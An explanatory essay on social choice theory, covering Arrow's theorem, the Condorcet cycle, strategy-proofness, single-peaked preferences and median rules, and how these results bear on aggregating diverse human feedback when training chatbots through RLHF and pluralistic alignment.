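# Aggregating diverse preferences into one consensus: impossibility and possibility results, and what they mean for pluralistic AI alignment

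## Preferences, consensus, and what a rule can be asked to do

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the differing preferences of a group's members into one ranking or choice for the group. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of this task, goes back to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to pick the winner of an election with more than two candidates. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have since applied the theory to elections, committees and welfare policy, and AI researchers have recently taken it up.

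Their reason is how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a function that gives each answer a single score, then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. If two people disagree about which answer is better, a single score can match only one of their views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats such disagreement as noise around a shared truth. That works well enough when people mostly agree on what a good answer is, but when their values differ, fitting the score amounts to holding an election under a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose. Pluralistic alignment attempts to build AI systems that reflect the variety of people's values instead of a single target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen,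 Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives it three aims. A model might lay out the range of reasonable answers, take on a given perspective when asked, or give different answers in the proportions that a population would.

### Five levels of caution

Suppose a group has to decide how a chatbot should reply when a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant all at once. The group chooses among five levels of caution. At level 1, the chatbot answers in full. At level 3, it gives general information and advises the user to see a doctor. At level 5, it declines to answer and refers the user to a doctor.

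The members of the group might be patients, doctors, employees of the company or AI models. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its judgments take the place of a person's in the training data. The mathematics is the same for people and models because it requires only that each member has a ranking.

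A *preference* is a ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning that it compares any two levels, and transitive, so a member who ranks level 2 at least as high as level 3, and level 3 at least as high as level 4, must rank level 2 at least as high as level 4. A *profile* is the list of all members' preferences, with one entry for each member. The *support* of a profile is the set of different preferences in it, regardless of how many members hold each. If ninety-nine members rank the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and one member ranks them in the reverse order, the profile has a hundred entries but the support has only two. A profile split evenly between those two rankings has the same support.

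A *ranking rule*, usually called a "social welfare function", turns each profile into one collective ranking of the options, which must itself be complete and transitive. A *choice rule*, or "social choice function", turns each profile into one chosen option. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains both terms and uses disagreeing RLHF annotators as one of its examples. A company that needs one level of caution for one question needs only a choice rule, while a function that scores every answer yields a full ranking.

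When members agree on a best option, they don't need a rule to choose one. The *consensus set* contains the options that every member ranks top. If one member ranks levels 2 and 3 equal first and another ranks level 3 alone at the top, the consensus set contains only level 3. But if one member ranks the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the consensus set is empty, because no level is at the top of both rankings. Level 3 is excluded because neither member ranks it first, even though it may look like the natural compromise.

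### The Condorcet cycle

Majority voting is the obvious thing to try when consensus fails. With two options and an odd number of members who all take a side, it always produces a winner. Condorcet found that with three options it can fail to produce one.

Let a stand for level 1, b for level 3 and c for level 5, and write abc for the ranking that puts a first, b second and c last. Ana wants as much information as possible, so her ranking is abc. Ben prefers the middle option and would rather the chatbot say too little than too much, so his ranking is bca. Chloe thinks a partial answer is the most dangerous kind, because users will act on it. She wants the chatbot to decline or, failing that, to tell the user everything, so her ranking is cab. They vote on the options two at a time.

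| Vote | Ana (abc) | Ben (bca) | Chloe (cab) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b wins 2–1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c wins 2–1 |

A majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Each of the three people has a ranking, but the majority's preferences are not transitive, so they do not form one. There is also no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option by majority.

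If the group votes in stages, the result depends on the order of the votes. If a faces b first, a wins but then loses to c. If b faces c first, the final winner is a, and if c faces a first, the final winner is b. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three levels. The same cycle can occur in a larger group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with a third of the population behind each ranking, where each option loses to another by a two-thirds majority.

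No choice rule that treats all members alike and all options alike can pick a single winner here, whether or not it uses majority voting. Suppose we rename the options so that a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a. Ana's ranking turns into Ben's, Ben's into Chloe's and Chloe's into Ana's, so the group has the same three rankings as before. A rule that treats all members alike must therefore pick the same winner. But if it also treats all options alike, the winner must change with the renaming, since every option does. To pick a single winner, a rule has to favour some option or some person, or else draw lots. Arrow's theorem gives a different impossibility result for ranking rules in general.

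### Four questions to ask of any rule

Rules for groups differ in a great many ways, but four questions bring out most of what matters:

1. Does the rule always give an answer, whatever the members' preferences are?
2. Does it respect unanimity?
3. Is it monotone, in the sense that the result moves in the right direction when preferences change?
4. How much do numbers and strength of feeling count?

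A rule can easily fail to give an answer. "Adopt whatever everyone ranks top" gives no answer for the two opposed people, and "adopt the Condorcet winner" gives none for Ana, Ben and Chloe. We can always add a default, such as having the chatbot use level 5 whenever the members disagree. The rule then covers every case, but it favors level 5.

A choice rule *respects unanimity* if it picks from the consensus set whenever that set is not empty. A ranking rule respects unanimity if it ranks x above y whenever everyone does. The second condition can rule out outcomes even when the consensus set is empty and the first rules out nothing. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA. No candidate is everybody's favourite, so the consensus set is empty. A choice rule could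 therefore pick D, whom nobody ranks first, and still respect unanimity. But all 21 voters rank B above D, so a ranking rule that respects unanimity cannot rank D first.

Even then, unanimity leaves A, B and C as possible winners, and there is an argument for each. A has the most first places, with eight, though thirteen voters rank A last. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Borda's method adds up each candidate's votes across all the two-way contests, and it elects B with 44 against 38 for C, largely because B beats D by 21 to 0. Respect for unanimity is therefore a minimum demand that rules out some bad results but settles very few disputes.

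Most voting rules take account of how many members hold each preference. Many are *anonymous*, which means that the result depends on these numbers and not on who the members are. A rule that looks only at the support, the set of preferences held by at least one member, also ignores the numbers, so it must treat a group that splits 99 to 1 between two preferences the same as one that splits 50 to 50 between them. That seems perverse in an election, but it may be easier to defend when the aim is to find something that every point of view can accept.

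A ranking does not record how strongly people feel. Suppose three members choose between level 1 and level 3. Two would each gain one unit of wellbeing from level 3, while the third would gain five from level 1. Majority vote selects level 3, though level 1 brings the larger total gain, five units against two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, between two options, weighted majority voting maximises total utility if each person's vote counts in proportion to what that person has at stake. To use such weights, somebody has to measure the stakes and compare them between people. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning, whereas the economist Amartya Sen argued that they can be justified when a planner is judging social welfare. Much of the disagreement over Arrow's theorem is about whether these comparisons are legitimate.

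### Three meanings of "monotone"

Almost everyone agrees that a rule should respond to preferences in the right direction. Theorists use "monotone" for at least three versions of this idea, which lead to very different theorems.

Call a rule *vote-monotone* if raising the winning option in someone's ranking never makes it lose. It is hard to see why anyone would want a rule without this property, but some rules in common use lack it. Plurality with runoff sends the two options with the most first places into a final vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters, here applied to the levels a, b and c:

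| Members | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | abc | abc |
| 5 | cab | cab |
| 4 | bca | bca |
| 2 | bac | abc |

In the first vote, a and b have six first places each and c has five. Option c drops out, its five supporters prefer a to b, and a wins by 11 to 6. In the second vote, two of b's supporters move a up to first place and nothing else changes. Option b now has four first places and drops out, its remaining supporters prefer c to a, and c wins by 9 to 8. By ranking a higher, the two members caused it to lose to c, the option they like least.

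*Maskin monotonicity*, named after the economist Eric Maskin, requires more. The winner must stay the winner whenever no option has overtaken it in anyone's ranking, even if the other options have changed places among themselves. With two options and no ties in the rankings, this is the same as vote-monotonicity. With three options the two conditions can differ, as they do under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins. Suppose ties go to the less cautious level, and two members have the ranking abc, two have bca and one has cba. Options a and b tie with two first places each, so a wins. Then the fifth member changes from cba to bca. Option a is still last in that ranking, so nothing has overtaken it, but b now has three first places and a loses. Plurality voting is therefore vote-monotone but not Maskin monotone.

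The example also shows why anyone would want such a strict condition. If the fifth member's true ranking is cba, that member gains by falsely reporting bca, because the outcome changes from their worst option to their second best. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can ever gain by misreporting. *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness* (Klaus and Bochet, 2013) states that the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem establishes that the two conditions are equivalent in its classic setting.

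The remaining meaning applies only when the options lie on a line, as the levels of caution do. A rule is *monotone along the scale* if the choice does not move down when the group's preferences shift upward. For a single person, one ranking is at least as high as another if it places a more cautious level above a less cautious one wherever the other does. For groups, Curello and Sinander, in *Single-crossing dominance*, compare the supports of the two profiles, meaning the sets of rankings that at least one person holds, so the number of people who hold each ranking does not affect whether the group has shifted.

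The rule that defaults to level 5 whenever the members have no shared first choice fails this test. Suppose one member ranks the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. They have no shared first choice, so the chatbot uses level 5. Later both change their ranking to 3, 2, 4, 1, 5. Before, their only preference for a higher level over a lower one was the second member's preference for 2 over 1. The new ranking keeps that preference and adds others, so both members have become more cautious. But they now agree on level 3, so the chatbot becomes less cautious, dropping from level 5 to level 3. The rule is still vote-monotone, since raising level 5 in someone's ranking cannot create agreement on a different level.

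These distinctions determine whether a theorem gives a possibility or an impossibility result. If there are at least three options and members may hold any ranking without ties, the only choice rules that respect unanimity and are Maskin monotone are dictatorships, in which one fixed member's favourite always wins. Curello and Sinander prove, by contrast, that a choice rule can respect unanimity and be monotone along the scale whenever the options form a closed and bounded set of numbers, as the five levels do. Both theorems hold for the same group and the same chatbot because their monotonicity conditions cover different changes of preferences. Maskin's condition applies to every change in which no option overtakes the winner. The condition along the scale applies only when one group's set of rankings is higher than the other's as a whole, which is not true of most changes of opinion.

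## Arrow's theorem and voting on a chatbot's answers

A company could let the public decide how its chatbot behaves. It would recruit a group that mirrors its users, ask each member to rank several answers to a question, combine the rankings into one, and train the model on the result. Even if everyone agrees that each member should count equally, the company still has to pick a rule for combining the rankings, and Arrow's theorem limits what such a rule can do.

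### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the theorem for a fixed set of options and a group of finite size. It lists five conditions on a ranking rule:

1. The rule gives a result for every profile, whatever rankings the members hold.
2. The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
3. If every member strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
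4. The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each member orders x and y.
5. No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options.

Accepting every profile is a strong requirement. With three options and ties allowed, one person can hold 13 different rankings, so three people can form 2,197 profiles, and the rule must handle all of them. Arrow required this because a group may have to choose a rule before it knows what its members prefer. The ban on dictators is weak by comparison, since a rule can satisfy it without treating members equally. The conditions don't include monotonicity, and the rule can't account for strength of feeling because members submit only rankings.

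Condition 4, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is the hardest to grasp. Majority voting satisfies it, because a vote between a and b needs no information about c. Borda's method violates it. With three options, the method amounts to giving two points for a first place and one for a second. Suppose three members rank the options abc and two rank them bca. Option b gets 7 points, a gets 6 and c gets 2. If the two members who ranked them bca switch to bac, a rises to 8 points and overtakes b, even though nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

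### Why only a dictatorship is left

A group is *decisive* on x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive on every pair of options. The proof shows that we can shrink a decisive group to one member.

The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all members of a group G prefer x to y and everybody else prefers y to x. Take a third option z and any profile in which G's members all prefer x to z. We can rearrange the rankings so that G's members rank x first, y second and z third, while everybody else puts y above both x and z, without changing how anyone compares x with z. The collective ranking for the rearranged profile puts x above y, by our assumption about G, and y above z, because everyone prefers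 y to z. By transitivity, it also puts x above z. By independence, x must also be above z in the collective ranking for the original profile, since everybody compares x with z the same way in both profiles. This holds however outsiders rank x and z, so G is decisive on x over z.

A similar rearrangement shows that G is decisive on z over y. This time G's members rank z first, x second and y third, and everyone else ranks both z and y above x. Repeating the two rearrangements shows that G is decisive on every pair of options.

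The rest of the proof uses the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe. We divide a decisive group of at least two people into two parts. Everyone in the first part has Ana's ranking, abc, everyone in the second has Ben's, bca, and everyone outside the group has Chloe's, cab. The whole decisive group prefers b to c, so the collective ranking puts b above c. If the collective ranking also puts a above c, the first part has won against everyone else, because they all prefer c to a. If it does not, then a is no higher than c and therefore lower than b, so the second part has won against everyone else, because they all prefer a to b. Either way, winning on one pair against everyone else makes that part decisive on every pair. We can keep dividing the decisive part in this way until it has only one member, who is a dictator.

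### How much to blame on independence

Arrow's impossibility depends mostly on independence, which the proof needs to carry a result from a rearranged profile back to the original one. Relaxing transitivity instead gains little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Allan Gibbard's result for rules that require strict preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, some fixed group prevails whenever its members agree, and each member can block any collective preference that goes against their own. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening independence.

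Arrow's own arguments for independence were weak. He gave the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, and argued that preferences about the dead candidate should not affect the choice among the living. But independence compares profiles in which people's preferences differ, and nobody's preferences change in his example. He later argued that we cannot observe people's preferences about options that are not available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied with the example of the 2000 American presidential election. Ralph Nader was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as any others, yet independence forbids using those opinions to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush.

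The case for independence is stronger with chatbots, because the list of options is partly an accident. A company generates a handful of answers and asks people to compare them, and it would be odd if the ranking of two answers depended on what else the model happened to produce. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and each gets 26% of first places, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. Such near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers.

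A voting rule can protect against duplicates without satisfying full independence, however. If the group drops one of the two floors and moves its votes to those voters' next choice, the Chinese restaurant wins again. Conitzer and colleagues therefore recommend a narrower condition, *independence of clones*, under which adding a near-copy of an option never changes whether some other option wins.

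### Choosing one answer instead of a ranking

A company that needs only one answer cannot avoid the impossibility just by asking for a winner instead of a whole ranking. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that when there are three or more options and members may hold any strict ranking, only dictatorships both respect unanimity and are Maskin monotone.

The same three rankings show the problem. Ana's is abc, Ben's is bca and Chloe's is cab. If the rule picks a and everyone then moves b to the bottom, Ana's ranking becomes acb and Ben's becomes cab, the same as Chloe's. No option has overtaken a in anyone's ranking, so a must still win, even though Ben and Chloe both now put c first. If the rule picks b, moving c to the bottom leaves Ben prevailing over two people who put a first. If it picks c, moving a to the bottom leaves Chloe prevailing over two people who put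 b first. So whatever the rule picks, one person gets their way against both of the others, and the full proof extends that person's power to every choice.

Maskin monotonicity causes the problem here, much as independence does in Arrow's theorem. In the original cycle, c lost to b, which was a reason not to choose c. Once everyone has moved b to the bottom, c beats both other options by majority, but the condition forbids the rule from switching to c.

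The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, has the same form but replaces Maskin monotonicity with strategy-proofness, which means that the rule never rewards a false report. With three or more options and all strict rankings allowed, a strategy-proof choice rule that respects unanimity must be a dictatorship. As mentioned earlier, strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity are equivalent, and the proof is short.

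Suppose a rule is strategy-proof, and one member's ranking changes without any option overtaking the winner w. Suppose also that this changes the winner to another option, v. If the member preferred v to w before the change, they could have gained by reporting the new ranking then. If they preferred w to v, they still do, because nothing has overtaken w, so they could now gain by reporting the old ranking. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases, so w must still win, which makes the rule Maskin monotone. Conversely, suppose a rule is Maskin monotone, but a member who prefers v to w can change the winner from w to v by lying. If that member instead reports v first and w second, v must still win, because nothing has overtaken v compared with the lie. But w must also win, because nothing has overtaken w compared with the member's true ranking. Only one option can win, so the member cannot gain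 by lying.

Borda's method can reward members for misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example, two members rank the options bac, but a beats b by 8 points to 7. If those two members report bca instead, b wins. The political scientist Iain McLean, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends independence on the ground that rules without it invite this sort of manipulation.

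The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that somebody can gain from a false report at some profile. It does not show how often this happens or whether anyone would know enough about the other members to exploit it. It also depends on allowing every strict ranking, as Klaus and Bochet stress for the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem. Bochet and Storcken (2008), in *Maximal Domains for Strategy-proof or Maskin monotonic Choice Rules*, give conditions under which narrower sets of preferences allow rules without a dictator. The best-known case is options arranged on a line.

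### Mishra's argument against universal alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) was an early attempt to apply impossibility theorems to RLHF in detail. As in the setting at the start of this section, raters who represent the users rank a model's outputs, and some rule combines their rankings. Mishra concluded from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model through RLHF while treating all raters equally. The paper's more dramatic conclusion, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone at once, rests on Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights.

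Arrow's theorem does not quite support the first conclusion. It establishes that no rule meets all five conditions, which is different from saying that no rule is better than the rest. Consider four rules that each break exactly one condition:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Copy one fixed member's ranking | No dictator |
| Rank the answers alphabetically | Unanimity |
| Vote on each pair by majority | Transitive ranking |
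| Use Borda's method | Independence |

Majority voting is preferable to the alphabetical rule because it fails only when the majority's preferences do not form a ranking, whereas the alphabetical rule ignores everyone's wishes. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) restate their earlier result that singles out majority rule, using a slightly different list of conditions. They show that if any voting rule meets all these conditions for some restricted range of preferences, majority rule does too. For every other rule, there is a range of preferences where majority rule meets all the conditions and that rule does not.

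Mishra also lists unanimity, independence, transitivity and the absence of a dictator, but leaves implicit the requirement that the rule accept every profile. Of these conditions, a developer is most likely to have grounds for relaxing the last, because raters' opinions about a chatbot are not arbitrary.

Mishra is right, though, that reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, here applied to the levels of caution a, b and c:

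| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abc |
| 4 | acb |
| 9 | bca |
| 4 | cab |
| 2 | cba |

Each of the three levels wins under a different voting rule. Borda's method picks c, with 25 points against 24 for b and 20 for a. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-place votes, removes c and then picks a by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, in which a beats b by 12 to 11, b beats c by 13 to 10, and c beats a by 15 to 8. The *ranked pairs* method drops the narrowest of these victories, a's over b, and so picks b.

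Two companies could therefore collect identical opinions and, by using different voting rules, train chatbots that behave differently. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule in the documentation they publish with a model. Because rules can disagree, this is good advice whether or not the impossibility argument from Arrow's theorem succeeds.

### Richer votes and sets of winners

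Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a collective one, so one response is to change what people submit or what the rule produces. Conitzer and colleagues propose letting raters give scores, approve as many answers as they like, or write comments that a language model would translate into preferences. They also suggest that the rule could pick a small set of answers, which the chatbot would merge into one reply listing the typical views.

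They also suggest aggregating preferences in a separate training step. In ordinary RLHF, each set of answers may have only one judge, and the reward model is trained on all the judgments together. Under their proposal, a jury would rank the same answers, and an explicit rule would combine the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would score an answer, simulate a representative sample of the public, and combine the predicted scores.

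Arrow's theorem applies differently to each of these proposals. The jury works with rankings, so the theorem fully applies. Its advantage is that somebody has to choose the rule openly. Scores avoid the theorem, provided that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Anyone who uses them therefore has to reject Arrow's view of such comparisons or find another justification for adding up the scores. Conitzer and colleagues mention that a theorem like Arrow's still holds for rules that return a set of acceptable options. Returning a set helps when the aim is to represent several views side by side rather than to find the best answer.

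Voters who score candidates still have an incentive to lie. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a voter who honestly rates one candidate 8 and another 7, but can better help the favourite win by reporting 10 and 1. They prove that if a voting rule is strategy-proof and almost always produces a clear winner, it can depend only on rankings.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example that seems to contradict this. Three people rate a single answer. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the group takes the average, the first person can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to their own view. If the group takes the median, the result is 6 whatever that person reports. The median is strategy-proof here because the group is choosing a number for one answer, and each person wants that number to be close to their own.

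The protection disappears when the group uses medians to choose between two answers. Suppose two people give the first answer 3 and 10, and both give the second answer 9. A third person honestly rates the answers 8 and 7. The medians are 8 and 9, so the second answer wins. The third person can make the first answer win by raising the 8 to a 10, which lifts that answer's median to 10.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people, with each principle giving a ranking of the possible answers. Arrow's theorem still applies. But a dictator would then be a principle that overrides all the others, and a developer might well want one. The objection to dictatorship is based on people's equal standing, which principles do not have.

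### Elections and reward models

Another reply is that training a chatbot differs too much from an election for the theorems to apply directly. Dai and Fleisig (2024) set out the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a short list of candidates, and the theory usually assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible answers are unlimited, and each rater sees only a few, which vary from rater to rater. RLHF also has to produce a scoring function that works for answers nobody has rated, whereas an election only has to produce a winner.

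Some familiar conditions therefore need rewriting. In Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, if everyone in the population would score one answer higher than another by more than some margin, the learned function must do so too. This applies even to answers and people absent from the training data. Their version of the Condorcet condition compares average scores across the population, so unlike a majority vote, it takes into account how strongly people feel. Other conditions have no clear equivalent. For example, the rule that an option must win if a majority ranks it first means little when the aim is not to pick a winner.

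They also consider strategic voting a less pressing problem in RLHF, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function. They cite work on a simpler learning task in which around 10% of participants had to coordinate to have a substantial effect. Their argument is plausible for a lone rater but less reassuring about an organised campaign, especially if the company invites the public to take part.

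Dai and Fleisig rightly warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem as showing that democracy through direct public input is untenable. But the differences they list don't make the theorem irrelevant. A scoring function puts any three answers in a complete and transitive order. If it must do this from everyone's rankings of those answers, whatever the rankings are, it cannot also meet Arrow's other conditions.

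### When the group is only a sample

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models the gap between the people a company asks and the people it serves. There are many issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes. For a chatbot, the issues are users' questions and the outcomes are possible answers. A mechanism receives a random sample in which each entry is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. It must then produce a collective ranking for every issue, including issues that nobody in the sample ranked.

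When each issue has only two outcomes, the mechanism can choose the output that agrees with the most entries in the sample. If the sample is large enough, this comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population. A mechanism with a wider variety of possible outputs needs a larger sample, because it can more easily fit the quirks of a small one. The independence condition is met automatically, because there is no third outcome.

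With three or more outcomes, an Arrow-like impossibility returns. Qiu assumes at first that the mechanism may output any combination of rankings, and asks for three things, each with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows:

- The mechanism respects unanimous preferences.
- Its ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the population compares those two.
- Unless the population is split exactly in half over two outcomes, it settles on one order for them.

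No mechanism achieves all three. Qiu needs no separate ban on dictators, because the sample does not record who holds which ranking, so nobody can have special influence. To prove the result, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, gives everyone in a block the same ranking, and treats the blocks as Arrow's voters. The requirement to settle on one order removes the element of chance, so Arrow's theorem applies. This requirement also excludes mechanisms that deliberately choose by lottery, which are another way to avoid the impossibility.

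A real model cannot produce every combination of rankings, because its answers to similar questions are linked. Qiu's stronger theorem allows for such links. The order "u above v" is *privileged* on an issue if, whenever the mechanism may output a ranking with v above u, it may also output the same ranking with u and v swapped. The impossibility still holds if privileged orders form a cycle on at least one issue, for example u above v, v above w and w above u. This theorem requires independence and a settled order only for pairs of outcomes that the mechanism can always swap in either direction.

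Qiu's example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of three defendants. Two are burglars, one of whom stole $5,000 and the other $50,000, and the jury considers it unfair to punish the smaller theft more harshly. For the lesser burglar, the jury can always switch towards leniency but not always towards harshness, so the privileged orders run in one direction and form no cycle. The third defendant is charged with an unrelated fraud, so the jury can rank the outcomes in any order. Every order is then privileged, and that one case is enough for the impossibility. A chatbot would meet the same condition if, for at least one question, training could put three answers in any order without affecting anything else.

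The result in the other direction is weaker. For any pattern of privileged orders without a cycle, Qiu constructs at least one set of permitted outputs that includes that pattern and allows all the conditions to hold together. Whether they can hold for every such set is an open question.

### Where the field stands

Researchers have largely moved on from asking whether a perfect voting rule exists. In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues cite Mishra's paper only as background. The researchers they review identify which voting rule a training method implicitly applies, find when that rule goes wrong, and design alternatives with provable guarantees. Halpern and colleagues also point out a difficulty outside Arrow's framework. A reward model can satisfy every condition we ask of it and still produce a chatbot that does not, because further training changes how often the chatbot gives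 each answer.

An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees usually concern the worst case, so they can exclude methods that perform well on realistic data. Arrow's theorem also concerns the worst case, since a rule violates its conditions by failing at even one possible preference profile. How often a rule fails in practice depends on the preferences people hold.

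## Options on one line, majority rule and the median

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concern rules that must handle every possible ranking. A group choosing among levels of caution may never produce most of those rankings. Someone whose favourite is level 2, for example, is unlikely to rank level 5 second and level 3 last. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes them less the further they lie to either side of their favourite, majority voting has a winner, which is the median of people's favourites.

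### Single-peaked preferences

A preference is *single-peaked* on a line if it has one favourite and, on each side of it, options nearer the favourite rank above those farther away. Options on opposite sides of the favourite can rank in either order. With five levels, for example, a person whose favourite is level 2 must rank level 3 above level 4 and level 4 above level 5, but can put level 1 anywhere after level 2. Of the 120 possible rankings without ties, 16 are single-peaked. A profile is single-peaked if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line.

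Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an equivalent test: for any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last of the three. Ana's ranking abc and Ben's ranking bca pass, but Chloe's ranking cab fails because she thinks b, the partial answer, is worse than either extreme. Rearranging the line doesn't help, because Ana ranks c last, Ben a and Chloe b, so someone ranks the middle option last in any order.

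### Why the median favourite wins

Suppose five people have single-peaked preferences, and their favourite levels are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The median is 2, the third of the five in order. Level 2 gets four votes against level 1, from everyone whose favourite is 2 or higher. It gets at least three votes against level 3, 4 or 5, from the people whose favourites are 1, 2 and 2, because those levels are all further than level 2 from their favourites.

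The argument works for any odd number of people. More than half have favourites at or below the median, so they prefer the median to anything higher. Likewise, more than half have favourites at or above it and prefer it to anything lower. The median favourite is therefore the Condorcet winner. An even group can have several unbeaten levels. If the favourites are 1, 2, 4 and 5, then levels 2, 3 and 4 are all unbeaten, because no majority prefers another level to any of them.

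Majority voting also gives a complete ranking when the group has an odd number of members. If three options formed a cycle, the middle one would lose to one of the outer options, and that option would lose to the other outer one. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that person would rank the middle option last, which single-peakedness forbids. Majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that it work for every profile.

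The median depends on how many people are on each side of it, but not on how far away they are or how much they care. If the person who wants level 4 changes their mind and wants level 5, the median is still level 2.

### Why nobody gains by misreporting

Suppose the group collects everyone's favourite and adopts the median. The two people who want level 2 have no reason to lie. The person who wants level 4 already counts as a vote above 2, so reporting 5 changes nothing, and reporting a lower level could only lower the median. The person who wants level 1 can only move the result further from 1, for example by reporting 3, which would raise the median to 3. With an average, people can gain by lying, as the earlier example of three people rating one answer showed.

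The median rule is also Maskin monotone here. People whose favourite is at or below the median prefer the median level to everything above it. If their rankings change but no option overtakes the median level, they still prefer it to everything above, so their favourites stay at or below it. Likewise, favourites at or above the median stay at or above it, so the median does not move. However, the median rule is not monotone along the scale, because that condition ignores how many people hold each ranking.

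The protection against lying depends on people's preferences as well as the rule. Suppose the favourites of Ana, Ben and Chloe are levels 1, 3 and 5, and Chloe likes level 3 least. If all three report truthfully, the median is 3. If Chloe reports 1 instead, the median becomes 1, her second choice.

### Moulin's fixed votes

The economist Hervé Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that share this protection. Consider rules that treat everyone alike and never pick an option when everybody prefers another. For single-peaked preferences on a given line, such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of people's favourites together with a set of fixed votes, numbering one fewer than the people. The designer chooses the fixed votes in advance. Five people need four of them, which makes nine votes in all. With favourites 1, 2,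 2, 4 and 5, different fixed votes give quite different results:

| Fixed votes | Result | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 2 | Median favourite |
| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | Second-highest favourite |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Highest favourite |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Level 3, unless all favourites lie on the same side of it |

A company that worries more about harmful answers than unhelpful ones could therefore make the rule reflect this without giving anyone a reason to lie. It could also get close to the average by spacing the fixed votes evenly. If values between the levels are possible, fixed votes at 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2 give a result of 2.6, compared with an average of 2.8.

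A designer can choose the fixed votes by deciding what should happen when each person wants either level 1 or level 5. As Elkind and colleagues explain, the designer can pick a result for each possible split, provided the result never falls as more people want level 5. Those choices determine the rule for every other case.

If the rule is allowed to pick an option that everybody likes less than some other option, it can have two more fixed votes. This adds rules that nobody would want. For example, with five people and six fixed votes at level 3, the result is always 3, even if everyone's favourite is 1.

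### Lining up the people instead of the options

A group with single-peaked preferences has a majority ranking, but sometimes no member holds that ranking. For example, suppose three people rank levels 1 to 4 in the orders 1234, 2341 and 3214. All three rankings are single-peaked, but the majority ranking is 2314, which none of them holds.

A different condition, *single-crossing*, guarantees that somebody holds the majority ranking. A profile is single-crossing if we can line up the people so that, on each pair of options, opinion switches at most once along the line. Economists use this condition in models of income tax, where if one voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone with a smaller income plausibly does too. With chatbots, the line might run from people who care most about getting information to people who care most about preventing harm.

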